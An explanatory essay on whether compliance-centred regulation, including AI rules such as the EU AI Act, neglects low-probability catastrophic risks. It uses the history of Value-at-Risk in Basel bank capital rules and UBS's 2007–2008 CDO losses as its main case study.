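# Does compliance-centred AI regulation neglect low-probability catastrophic risks?

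## What does it mean for a rule to neglect catastrophic risk?

Compliance-centred regulation works mainly by having firms follow set procedures, document them and show that they followed them. Governments use it for food, chemicals and banking, and increasingly for artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that it handles harms that happen often and leave records well, but tends to neglect catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large economic loss. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "neglect" means, because they often have different failures in mind.

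In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the main statement of the argument about AI, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) held that the draft laws of 2021–2023 mostly targeted immediate harms. *The risk management of nothing* (Power 2009) made an older version of the argument about finance, criticising banks' risk management for following the "logic of the audit trail" instead of confronting how far institutions depended on one another. Banking is the usual comparison because there are records from before and after a failure. Regulators relied on a measured quantity, saw enormous losses in 2007–2009 and then rewrote the rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) calls the problem of governing frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, "structurally analogous" to the one bank regulators faced before 2008.

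American food-safety rules for juice are an example of compliance-centred regulation. They require the producer to write a hazard plan, known as a HACCP plan. The producer lists hazards, such as bacteria, picks the points in production where it can prevent them, sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum temperature, and logs the readings. Inspectors check the plan and the logs, so they do not need to know the plant as well as its managers do.

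Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, call this management-based regulation and recommend it for AI because, they argue, AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed technical rules. They class the European Union's AI Act as largely management-based, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to run a continuous risk-management process. They also cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP rules came in, so the approach can do some good. But researchers could detect that improvement only because food poisoning is common enough to count.

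### Expected loss and the tail

Risk analysts describe a hazard by its probability, how likely it is over some period, and its severity, how much harm it does if it happens. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost over a very long run of years. Suppose that hazard A causes 1,000 incidents a year at $1 million each:

1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion a year.

Hazard B is a single event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year, at a cost of $1 trillion:

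1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

The expected losses are equal, but the two hazards would look very different to a regulator. If A's incidents occur independently of one another, the yearly count will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in roughly 95 years out of 100. One year of records is enough to estimate the expected loss from A, and the effect of a safety measure that halves the number of incidents will show up within months. B causes no losses in 999 years out of 1,000, so the chance that it does not happen in ten years is 0.999^10, or about 99%.

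Anyone should therefore expect a clean decade from B, even if B is ten times as likely as they thought, since at a yearly chance of 1 in 100 the probability of a clean decade is still about 90%. Someone who began by thinking yearly chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 equally plausible should, after ten clean years, be only about 52% confident in the lower one. It would take roughly 3,000 clean years to rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level of confidence.

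The same arithmetic affects which safeguards people pay for. A measure that removes a tenth of A's incidents saves $100 million a year, which appears in the next annual return. Cutting B's yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 saves $900 million a year in expectation, but it raises the probability of a clean decade only from 99.0% to 99.9%. Because nobody could detect that change, a safety manager who has to show results will spend the money on A.

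B is an example of tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely and very costly. The name comes from the graph of possible losses, where such outcomes lie in the thin far end. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence precisely because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as the same thing. They defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*:

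R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

An analyst can sort the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve showing the chance of a loss at least as large as any given amount. The curve of yearly losses drops almost to zero a little beyond $1 billion for A, but stays flat at 1 in 1,000 up to $1 trillion for B. The expected loss reduces each curve to one number, so it doesn't show this difference between the hazards.

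People can mistake a good record on frequent harms for evidence about rare ones. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel under the former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates before the accident. The panel concluded that BP had misread this improvement as a sign that its processes were safe too, according to CBS News (*Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*). In a 2007 safety advisory, the US Department of Energy likewise said that using injury rates to measure process safety had hindered BP's perception of process risk. BP chose the measure itself, so the case does not show a fault in any regulation, but it does show that even an experienced company can make this mistake.

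### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The example gave B a known probability, which real risks often lack. Car insurers know what accidents look like and can estimate the odds from millions of past cases. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already understand liver damage and what it costs, but not how often this drug causes it. They contrast such cases with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Following earlier writers, they use "radical uncertainty" for cases in which people cannot complete the list either. Both conditions can be called "deep uncertainty". Carpenter and colleagues think that frontier AI presents both, since nobody has yet imagined some of the harms it might cause. They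 warn especially against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that a lack of data doesn't rule out assigning a probability. They treat probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, which people need when data is thin. They were responding to critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety, who worried less about the scenarios in the study than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that no list of scenarios is ever complete, but proposed adding a final row labelled "other" and asking what evidence bears on its probability. That estimate will never have much evidence behind it, but leaving the row out amounts to assigning it a probability of zero.

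People disagree about how governments should respond to deeply uncertain risks. The computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil argue that such risks should not drive policy. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise numbers. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, whose paper HealthExec summarised in *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, reasons that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and she favours rules specific to each use. A legislature that agreed with Howell might deliberately leave an unquantifiable catastrophe out of its rules. That would be a policy choice, open to argument, whereas neglect means leaving the catastrophe out without having decided to.

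### Three versions of the claim

The simplest version of the claim is that the rule never requires anyone to consider the catastrophe. For example, a juice rule might require a plan for bacteria but include nothing on deliberate poisoning. A firm could comply perfectly for decades without ever considering poisoning.

A rule can neglect a catastrophe by discounting it, which means requiring firms to consider it but prescribing a method that understates the risk. One such method is Value-at-Risk, the loss that will not be exceeded over a set period with a set probability, such as 99%. At 99% over one year, Value-at-Risk for hazard B is zero, because B's yearly chance is below 1%. Estimating probabilities only by counting past incidents also gives zero for any catastrophe that has not happened yet. Both methods can therefore assign zero to a hazard with an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

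Displacement is the most serious charge because it increases tail risk, whereas omission and discounting leave that risk unchanged, perhaps with some false reassurance. A rule displaces risk when it rewards firms for moving it to where the regulator's method does not measure it. Suppose a regulator fines firms for each recorded incident, and one firm finds a way to replace hazard A with hazard B. Its recorded losses fall from $1 billion a year to nothing in almost every year, but the expected harm is unchanged, and the firm has not lied to anyone.

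Critics often add that the neglect is structural, meaning that the rule's design would leave the catastrophe out even if firms complied in good faith and inspectors were diligent. This excludes many ordinary regulatory failures. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms under management-based rules may just "go through the motions", and that somebody has to audit them to prevent it. If a firm misses a catastrophe because it copied out last year's plan, the remedy is better enforcement. More inspectors would not fix structural neglect, because they would be checking that firms had faithfully followed a method that leaves the catastrophe out.

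The sweeping claim that all compliance-centred rules must neglect catastrophic risk has counterexamples. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sends insurers a yearly data call. In 2024, Carpenter and colleagues relate, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified. This compliance exercise concerned a catastrophe that has never happened. The US National Academies (2018), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, likewise found that regulators use management-system rules to address the risk of major accidents, usually in combination with narrower rules aimed at specific sources of danger. A rule's procedural form therefore does not by itself produce neglect, which depends on what the procedure makes people examine and what happens to their answers.

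### What would count as evidence

Whether a catastrophe has happened yet is poor evidence of whether a rule neglects catastrophic risk. Under hazard B, ten years without a catastrophe are 99% likely even if the rule does nothing, and a single disaster can strike an industry whose rules were sound. The National Academies acknowledged that it is difficult to show how a regulation affects catastrophic risk. The evidence has to come from outside the accident record, and each version of the claim needs a different kind.

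Omission is the easiest kind of neglect to check, because the evidence is the legal text. If a rule's duties, required hazard lists and reporting triggers all concern harm to individual users or familiar kinds of incident, that is evidence of omission. A clause that names a mass-casualty event and requires someone to analyse it is evidence against omission, and AI law has such clauses. Mehta thinks the comparison with pre-2008 banking is a good one, but points to the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a defined class of large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Some AI rules may well omit catastrophic risk, but AI law as a whole does not.

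A rule's text is not enough to show whether it discounts catastrophic risk. An investigator needs the scoring grids, the cut-offs and the data behind the probabilities, and ideally some completed assessments, to follow a scenario from the form to a decision. The investigator also needs a benchmark for how much weight is too little. The least demanding benchmark is parity, which means that a hazard with an expected loss of $1 billion a year should get about as much attention as any other hazard with that expected loss. A method that falls short of parity discounts the catastrophe even by the standards of someone who thinks rare disasters deserve no special weight. Where deep uncertainty rules out a probability estimate, the investigator should check whether the method treats the blank as a zero. Evidence against discounting would be a firm that delayed a product, or paid for a safeguard, because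 of a scenario it considered very unlikely. A required stress test, which estimates what a specified severe scenario would do, also counts against discounting if its result can change a decision. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that ordinary validation checks whether a model is accurate on average, while stress testing examines the tail.

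General impressions of risk regulation are of limited help in identifying neglect. According to a 2024 report on AI enforcement for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), risk regulation has handled predictable and easily quantified harms better than "unknown unknowns". That pattern is equally consistent with omission and discounting, and it could also arise if regulators tried hard but the problem was difficult.

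Testing for displacement requires data on firms' behaviour from before and after a rule came into force. Displacement would show up as a fall in the risks that the rule measures and a rise in those it does not, with the largest shift among the firms that the rule constrains most. If unmeasured risk grew just as fast at firms outside the rule, something else probably caused the increase. But the regulator will often have no figures for unmeasured risk, because the rule never required anyone to collect them.

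## What did Value-at-Risk measure, and what did it leave out?

Banks used Value-at-Risk (VaR) as a management tool before it became part of regulation. Around 1990 the chairman of JPMorgan, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a one-page summary of the bank's trading risks at 4:15 every afternoon. To combine positions in bonds, shares and currencies, the staff estimated how much the bank could lose on all of them together by the next day. JPMorgan published its method in 1994 as RiskMetrics. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), by the economist Jón Daníelsson, notes that the bank reported an average daily VaR of $36 million at the 95% level for 1996, which means that it expected to lose more than roughly that amount on one trading day in twenty. According to the Columbia Business School teaching note *Value at Risk (A)*, trading disasters at Barings Bank, Orange County and Metallgesellschaft drew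 other firms and their regulators to such methods.

Bank supervisors turned to VaR after a dispute with banks over a cruder rule. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree common standards for international banks, wanted banks to hold capital against trading losses. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula. Banks objected that it gave too little credit for diversification and did not fit their own systems, which they considered far more accurate. According to the Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995), fifteen banks then ran the same test portfolio of about 350 positions through their own models. The raw results varied widely, and only slightly more than half were close together even after the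 Committee allowed for ambiguous instructions and different treatments of options. The Committee still found the exercise reassuring enough to go ahead with an approach based on banks' own models.

In January 1996 the Committee amended its capital accord to let banks use their own VaR models, and supervisors in the main financial centres had until the end of 1997 to apply the change. Banks measured their own risk and supervisors checked the method and the records, much as inspectors check a juice producer's hazard plan. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, expected this to bring capital charges closer to each bank's true exposure.

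### The 1996 capital rule

VaR needs a period and a probability. If L is the loss over the period, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount ℓ that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding:

VaR₉₉ = min{ℓ : P(L > ℓ) ≤ 0.01}

The Basel Committee's *Market Risk Amendment* (2005), an updated text of the 1996 rule, sets the period at ten trading days. The Committee chose ten because a bank in a falling market may be unable to sell quickly. Banks had to recalculate VaR every day, using at least one year of past prices. They could also estimate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Strictly, that shortcut requires daily price changes to be independent and normally distributed, with constant volatility.

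The capital charge was the higher of two amounts:

capital = max{yesterday's VaR, (3 + p) × average VaR over the last 60 business days}

The multiplier was at least three, and a supervisor could set it higher for a bank with weak risk management. The penalty p, between 0 and 1, depended on backtesting, which checks a risk model by counting how often actual losses exceeded its forecast. Over the most recent 250 trading days, about a year, banks compared each day's trading result with the one-day 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 "exceptions", or losses larger than VaR, in that period. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted the number of exceptions into three zones. The last column below gives the resulting charge for a bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million, and so a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million.

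| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | $95 million |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 0.40, rising to 0.85 | $108–122 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | $126 million |

Luck affects the number of exceptions considerably. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more in a year, and a poor one that covers only 97% of days has a 12.8% chance of producing four or fewer. So a bank in the yellow zone could argue that it had been unlucky, although it had the burden of proof. In the red zone, the increase in its capital requirement was almost automatic.

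Banks called the multiplier of three excessive. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the reasons for keeping it: large price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, correlations can change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. A year earlier, the Committee had acknowledged that even with a 99% VaR "extreme market conditions are excluded". So the Committee knew what VaR left out, and the multiplier was partly an allowance for it.

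### Two portfolios with the same VaR

A multiplier enlarges every VaR in the same proportion, so it is a blunt allowance for losses that had no effect on the VaR. Suppose that portfolio A has a 2% chance of losing 10, while portfolio B has a 1.5% chance of losing 10 and a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. Otherwise, neither loses anything. Each has a 2% chance of a loss, which is more than 1%, so neither can have a 99% VaR of zero. The chance of losing more than 10 is zero for A and 0.5% for B, both below 1%, so both portfolios have a 99% VaR of 10.

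With a multiplier of three, the charge is 30 for either portfolio. This covers A's worst loss three times over, but only 3% of B's. If B's worst loss were a million instead of a thousand, its VaR would still be 10.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases, separates the two portfolios. In the worst 1% of cases A always loses 10, whereas B loses 1,000 in half of them and 10 in the other half:

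ES₉₉(A) = 10

ES₉₉(B) = 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10 = 505

In general, the 99% expected shortfall is the average of the VaRs at every level from 99% to 100%:

ES₉₉ = (1/0.01) × ∫ VaRᵤ du, with u running from 0.99 to 1

Expected shortfall also registers the hazard described earlier, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss, whose VaR was zero. The loss occurs in a tenth of the worst 1% of years, so the expected shortfall is $100 billion.

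The equal charges for A and B also fail the parity test, because B's expected loss is 5.15, about 26 times A's 0.2. The rule therefore discounts B's large loss, even though the bank's model includes it.

Backtesting would not have exposed the problem. If B's odds applied to each trading day, its losses would exceed VaR 1.25 times a year on average, and it would be in the green zone in about 99 years out of 100. A loss of 1,000 would count as one exception, the same as a loss of 11. The Basel Committee told supervisors to be more concerned about losses far beyond VaR, but the scoring table does not include the size of an exception.

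Expected shortfall has weaknesses too. A year of trading contains only two or three days from the worst 1%, so their average depends heavily on the single largest loss. Daníelsson, who thought expected shortfall better than VaR in theory, accepted that it needs much more data to backtest. Expected shortfall also depends on what the bank has put into the model. If the bank's records contained no loss of 1,000 and nobody had thought to add one, the model would give B an expected shortfall of 10, the same as A's. The Basel Committee nevertheless switched to expected shortfall at the 97.5% level after the financial crisis.

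### Diversification and short memories

People generally expect a risk measure to fall, or at least not rise, when an investor spreads money across different assets. The mathematical version is subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two portfolios held together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR can violate this requirement. Daníelsson gives an example devised by Marco Avellaneda, in which a $100 bond pays $2 with probability 99% and loses its whole value with probability 1%. One investor puts $10,000 into a single issuer's bonds, and another spreads the same sum over 100 issuers whose defaults are independent.

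The first investor has a 99% chance of gaining $200 and a 1% chance of losing everything. That 1% lies beyond the 95% cut-off, so the VaR is minus $200, a gain. The diversified investor has about an 8% chance of three or more defaults, which is above the 5% that the cut-off excludes. Three defaults cost $300, less $194 in payments from the other 97 bonds, so the VaR is $106. The first investor is therefore safer by this measure, despite the chance of losing everything.

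A bank that adds up the VaRs of its trading desks therefore cannot treat the total as an upper limit on its overall VaR. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The problem does not arise when returns follow a normal distribution, and Daníelsson thought it might fade far enough into the tail, though he left open whether 99% was far enough.

The choice of past data could matter more. The rule required at least one year of data, and according to Daníelsson most supervisors did not allow more. Many banks used historical simulation, which applies each past day's price changes to the bank's current positions and reads the VaR off the resulting list of gains and losses. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Daníelsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) pointed out that this method gives a probability of zero to any loss larger than the worst in that list. Whether the data included the October 1987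 stock market crash made a huge difference to the VaR.

The main alternative was to assume that returns follow a normal distribution, which allows for losses larger than any on record but greatly underestimates their probability. The three economists compared the methods on 500 random portfolios of US shares over about 1,000 trading days from 1993 to 1996. An accurate 99% VaR would have produced ten exceptions per portfolio. The normal method averaged 16 and historical simulation about 8. At the 99.95% level, the normal method averaged 3.55 exceptions against an expected 0.5, so its relative error was larger further into the tail.

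They thought the fixed multiplier of three was too high, and did not conclude that banks needed more capital. They proposed cutting the multiplier and widening the penalty for bad models. Under the existing rule, a bank could not get its multiplier below three by building a more accurate model, so it had little reason to replace a method that understated VaR.

### Selling insurance against a crash

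A bank can also lower its VaR by rearranging its risks with put options, which pay their owner when the price of an asset falls below an agreed level. The seller collects a fee and covers any payout. In *Optimal Risk Management Using Options* (1999), Ahn and colleagues worked out which put option a firm should buy to minimise its VaR. Daníelsson later extended the idea to a bank that both buys and sells options.

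Suppose a bank has a 99% VaR of 100 and wants to lower it to 60. It buys puts that cover its losses beyond 60. It pays for them by selling three times as many puts on the same assets, which pay out only if the market falls far enough that the bank would originally have lost more than 100. After a fall that would have cost it 90, the puts it owns pay 30, and it loses 60. It can lose more than 60 only in the 1% of cases where it would previously have lost more than 100, so its VaR is now 60. At the minimum multiplier, its capital charge drops from 300 to 180.

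In a crash that would have cost the bank 200 without these puts, the puts it owns pay 140 and the puts it sold cost 300, so the bank loses 360.

This is displacement, and Daníelsson observed that the bank would be acting within its rights. He thought a limit on expected shortfall would close the loophole, because that average would include the added crash losses. He described the trade as a possibility and gave no example of a bank that had made it.

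### How a VaR limit can deepen the worst losses

Displacement can happen even when no one intends to mislead. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), modelled an investor who chooses the best balance of risk and return while keeping the chance of ending below a set level of wealth to no more than, say, 1%. They compared this investor with one who has the same tastes and starting wealth but no such limit.

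In moderately bad markets, the investor with the limit buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst 1% of outcomes, this investor has no protection and ends up poorer than the investor without a limit. In the example behind several of the paper's charts, both start with $1, and the limit requires a 99% chance of finishing with at least 90 cents. The investor without a limit borrows to hold $1.60 of shares for each dollar of wealth, and finishes with 45 cents or less in the worst 1% of outcomes. The paper's formula gives 40 cents or less for the investor with the limit, who is about 11% poorer in each of those outcomes.

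A Value-at-Risk limit restricts how often an investor's wealth falls below a floor, but not how far it falls. Insurance against a crash costs more than insurance against an ordinary bad year, even when the two are equally likely, because money is worth most when nearly everyone is losing it. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst 1% uninsured. The investor pays for that insurance by giving up some wealth in all the other outcomes, including the crash.

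Basak and Shapiro then replaced the VaR limit with a cap on expected losses below the floor, weighted by the cost of insuring against them. In the worst outcomes, an investor under that cap ends up richer than one with no limit.

Their result assumes that the investor can buy cover against any outcome at some price, that prices never jump, and that the limit applies only to wealth at the end of the period. Real banks recalculated VaR daily, and the Basel rule required them to hold more capital as VaR rose instead of capping it. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) found that adding price jumps makes the investor insure more and reduces the problem.

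Researchers also disagree about the wider effect on markets. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile when markets fall. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg built on the same model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. The model is good evidence that honest compliance with a VaR limit can make a crash worse for the investor, but weaker evidence that the 1996 rule did so.

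### The warning of May 2001

By 2001 the Basel Committee was planning Basel II, which would extend VaR-style modelling to losses on loans and to operational failures. On 31 May, seven academics and analysts sent it *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). They included Daníelsson, the mathematician Paul Embrechts and the economists Charles Goodhart and Hyun Song Shin. The paper argued that the proposals could make financial crises more likely, and urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late".

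Their main objection concerned endogenous risk, the risk that people create or increase by reacting to prices, models and rules. VaR models treat market risk like the weather, as something that forecasts cannot change. But when a bank sells shares because its measured risk has risen, it pushes their price down. This hardly matters in calm markets, since other people are buying for their own reasons. In a crisis, banks with similar models reach their limits and sell at the same time, which lowers prices further and raises everyone's measured risk.

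Their example was the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened after Russia's default that August, many of them tried to exit the same trade at once.

A capital rule can worsen a sell-off by removing potential buyers. Some banks would buy cheap assets in a falling market, but a VaR limit stops them from taking on the extra risk. In *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders*, Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2001) simulated a market with and without such limits and found that prices were lower and fell further with them. The response to the Committee went further and argued that VaR regulation could cause a collapse that would not otherwise happen.

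The paper also argued that 99% was the wrong confidence level. Losses should exceed a one-day 99% VaR about 2.5 times a year, and the ten-day VaR used for capital about once in four years. Capital rules are supposed to protect against the failure of the banking system, which is far rarer, and a bank's record at the 99% level reveals little about that danger.

The response explained the mechanism better than it showed how much the rule was to blame. It also cited the crash of 1987, when many funds were following a strategy that required them to sell as prices fell. No VaR rule existed then, and Daníelsson acknowledged that regulation had played no direct role. The turmoil of 1998 came less than a year after the rule took effect, when banks were using similar models for their own purposes anyway. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor and VaR's best-known academic defender, argued that there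 was no evidence that VaR-based systems destabilise the financial system, as Risk.net reported in *VAR "not to blame" for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002).

### The case for VaR

VaR's defenders presented it as a summary of what a bank could lose under normal market conditions, not as a measure of catastrophic losses. It is useful for that purpose because it expresses the risk of very different positions in the same unit, so a manager can compare trading desks, or one week with the next. A bank can also check it against results within months, which nobody can do with an estimate of a once-in-a-century loss. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, stressed that VaR figures contain estimation error, but still called VaR an "indispensable tool".

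The trader and writer Nassim Taleb disagreed with Jorion mainly about the remedy. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) wrote that they agreed on many core points. Taleb wanted to suspend VaR in its existing form, which he considered potentially dangerous malpractice, while Jorion wanted to supplement it with other methods.

The Basel rule supplemented Value-at-Risk with stress tests. Every bank that used its own model had to run them, and the Basel Committee required them to include low-probability events. Banks had to give supervisors the results of simulated scenarios, which could include the crash of 1987, the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993, and the fall in bond prices in early 1994. They also had to devise scenarios that would do the most damage to their own positions. Senior managers reviewed the results, and if a test exposed a serious weakness, supervisors expected the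 bank to hedge against it or cut its exposure. By 2005 the Committee also told banks that modelled the risks of individual securities to allow for rare, severe events beyond the 99% cut-off in their internal assessments of capital.

The rule explicitly required banks to consider rare events. But it used a formula to convert VaR into required capital and had no such formula for the stress tests, whose effect depended on the judgement of managers and supervisors. A bank holding portfolio B could have run the test, found the loss of 1,000 and reported it to its board and its supervisor, and its capital charge at the minimum multiplier would still have been 30.

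## How far was Value-at-Risk to blame for the losses of 2007–2009?

Some bankers first explained their losses as bad luck. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely returns spread around their average. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, if returns follow a normal distribution, a daily loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years, and a loss of 25 about once in 10^135 years.

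How often a 25-standard-deviation loss should occur depends on how fat the distribution's tails are. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed alternative, such a loss occurs about once in 300 years, although Dowd and his co-authors thought that fatter tails would make no practical difference. Viniar's remark is therefore better evidence of a badly wrong model than of extraordinary luck. It is weak evidence against the capital rule, though, because he was explaining losses at a hedge fund that Goldman ran.

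### Haldane's diagnosis

Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, also concluded that the models were wrong. In his February 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, he argued that banks had fitted them to a "Golden Decade", roughly 1998 to 2007, that was far calmer than the longer record. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year recession, which meant a 1.4% fall in output based on the 25 years before 2007, but a 3.8% fall based on the record back to 1857. A bank could therefore comply fully while testing itself against a recession little more than a third as deep as the longer record implied.

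The problem was harder to see in share prices, because the standard deviation of monthly UK share returns was 4.1% both in the calm decade and over the previous three centuries. But the long record contained far more extreme months, so a model that matched recent volatility would have looked right and still understated the chance of a crash. Haldane estimated that someone who used the calm decade in mid-2007 to price insurance against falling UK share prices would have undercharged by around 45% for ordinary cover and by nearly 90% for cover that paid out only after prices had halved.

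Bank of England staff also estimated VaR for a group of UK banks. Adding crisis data raised the estimates by almost 60% on average, and assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time raised the median by around another 40%. Together the two corrections slightly more than double the estimate, an error that the Basel multiplier of three would have covered. On these figures, stale data and neglected links between banks are not enough to explain why trading capital ran out. However, the staff used the banks' share prices and a 90% confidence level, so their estimates are not the 99% VaRs that banks calculated for their trading positions.

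Haldane blamed three market failures. He called one disaster myopia, in which people think a disaster less likely the longer ago it last happened, until they treat the chance as zero. Both bankers and officials suffered from it, and the tests that officials required relied too heavily on the good years.

Network externalities arise because a bank's safety depends on its trading partners and on their own partners, whom it cannot see. To predict the effects of Lehman Brothers' failure, a bank would have needed to know how the whole financial system was connected. The academics who wrote to the Basel Committee in 2001 had also warned that banks' risks were connected, although they emphasised forced selling more than missing information.

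Haldane's evidence for misaligned incentives came from a seminar that the Bank and the FSA held with financial firms before the crisis. Officials asked why the firms' stress tests were so mild. According to Haldane, the other bankers stared at their shoes when one of them answered that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If such a shock came, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

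This is one anonymous remark, which an official recounted after the crisis had proved it right, but a later exercise gives it some support. When the Bank and the FSA asked banks to run a common severe scenario, some replied that it would take months because they did such work only once a year, for Basel II. Haldane called the tests "regulatory camouflage". His criticism applies as much to stress tests as to VaR.

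### Losses beyond VaR

Backtesting records are more direct evidence because they concern the VaRs that banks calculated for their own trading positions. The quarterly figures below come from FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, and the annual figures come from the 2008 annual report of the Swiss bank UBS.

| Bank | Period | Confidence level | Exceptions (days with losses above VaR) | Expected from an accurate model |
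|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Third quarter of 2007 | 95% | 10 | about 3 |
| Credit Suisse | Third quarter of 2007 | 99% | 7 | about 0.6 |
| UBS | Third quarter of 2007 | 99% | 16 | about 0.6 |
| UBS | All of 2007 | 99% | 29 | 2.5 |
| UBS | All of 2008 | 99% | 50 | 2.5 |

Ten exceptions in 250 days put a bank in the Basel red zone, and UBS had more than ten in a single quarter. They were its first since 1998, although an accurate model would have produced about twenty in the intervening years. UBS's VaR was evidently too high for calm markets and much too low for turbulent ones, and years of clean backtests gave no warning of the change.

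UBS attributed the exceptions in 2008 mainly to extreme price moves and to hedges that stopped moving in line with the positions they protected. Its model used five years of past data, so it was slow to reflect the turmoil. UBS then improved the model and added the recent data, and exceptions fell from 25 in the last quarter of 2008 to two in the first quarter of 2009, according to UBS's *quarter report 1Q09* (2009).

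From January 2008, UBS excluded its subprime mortgage positions, the holdings that did it the most damage, from VaR. All 50 exceptions that year therefore arose on the rest of its trading book.

### The $50 billion that UBS's risk reports missed

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, of which $21.7 billion was on "super senior" collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many debt securities, here mostly backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and pays its investors in a fixed order. Super senior investors are paid first, so rating agencies gave their securities the top grade, AAA. UBS assembled CDOs to sell, but the super senior portions paid too little interest to attract many buyers, and it kept them. It held $50 billion of them before the crisis began.

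According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), staff regarded these hedged holdings as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key internal risk reports. Senior managers saw only net positions, which excluded the hedged holdings. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2–4% of losses, so a $1 billion holding could be left out entirely with just $20–40 million of protection.

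The holdings also needed little regulatory capital. UBS's ten-day VaR averaged 509 million Swiss francs in 2007, when a franc was worth somewhat less than a dollar. At the minimum multiplier of three, that implies a capital charge of about 1.5 billion francs for the entire trading book, before any add-ons. Backtesting could show that UBS's model was wrong, but even the maximum penalty would have raised the charge to only about 2 billion francs, less than a tenth of the write-downs on super senior CDOs alone.

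Super senior CDOs resembled portfolio B in the earlier example, with a low VaR and a small chance of an enormous loss. They paid so little that the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale. The traders do not seem to have been gaming the rule. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The desk added to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its managers believed their own reports.

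UBS's own report to shareholders, in April 2008, was harsher about pay. It said that the bank's compensation system gave "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", according to Lanka Business Online, and that risk controllers had not sufficiently challenged the CDO desk. Risk.net's summary, *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, gave lack of attention, overconfidence and poor procedures as the root causes of the losses. These accounts are compatible, since a bonus system can make people less curious about a risk without anyone deciding to hide it.

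The Basel Committee, which wrote the capital rule, also found fault with it. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that the capital required for trading positions had "proved insufficient to absorb losses". It said that ten-day VaR had not adequately captured credit risk or the risk that markets would become illiquid, and had given banks an incentive to take on tail risk. Banks had also exploited differences between the capital rules for assets they traded and for assets they held as long-term investments.

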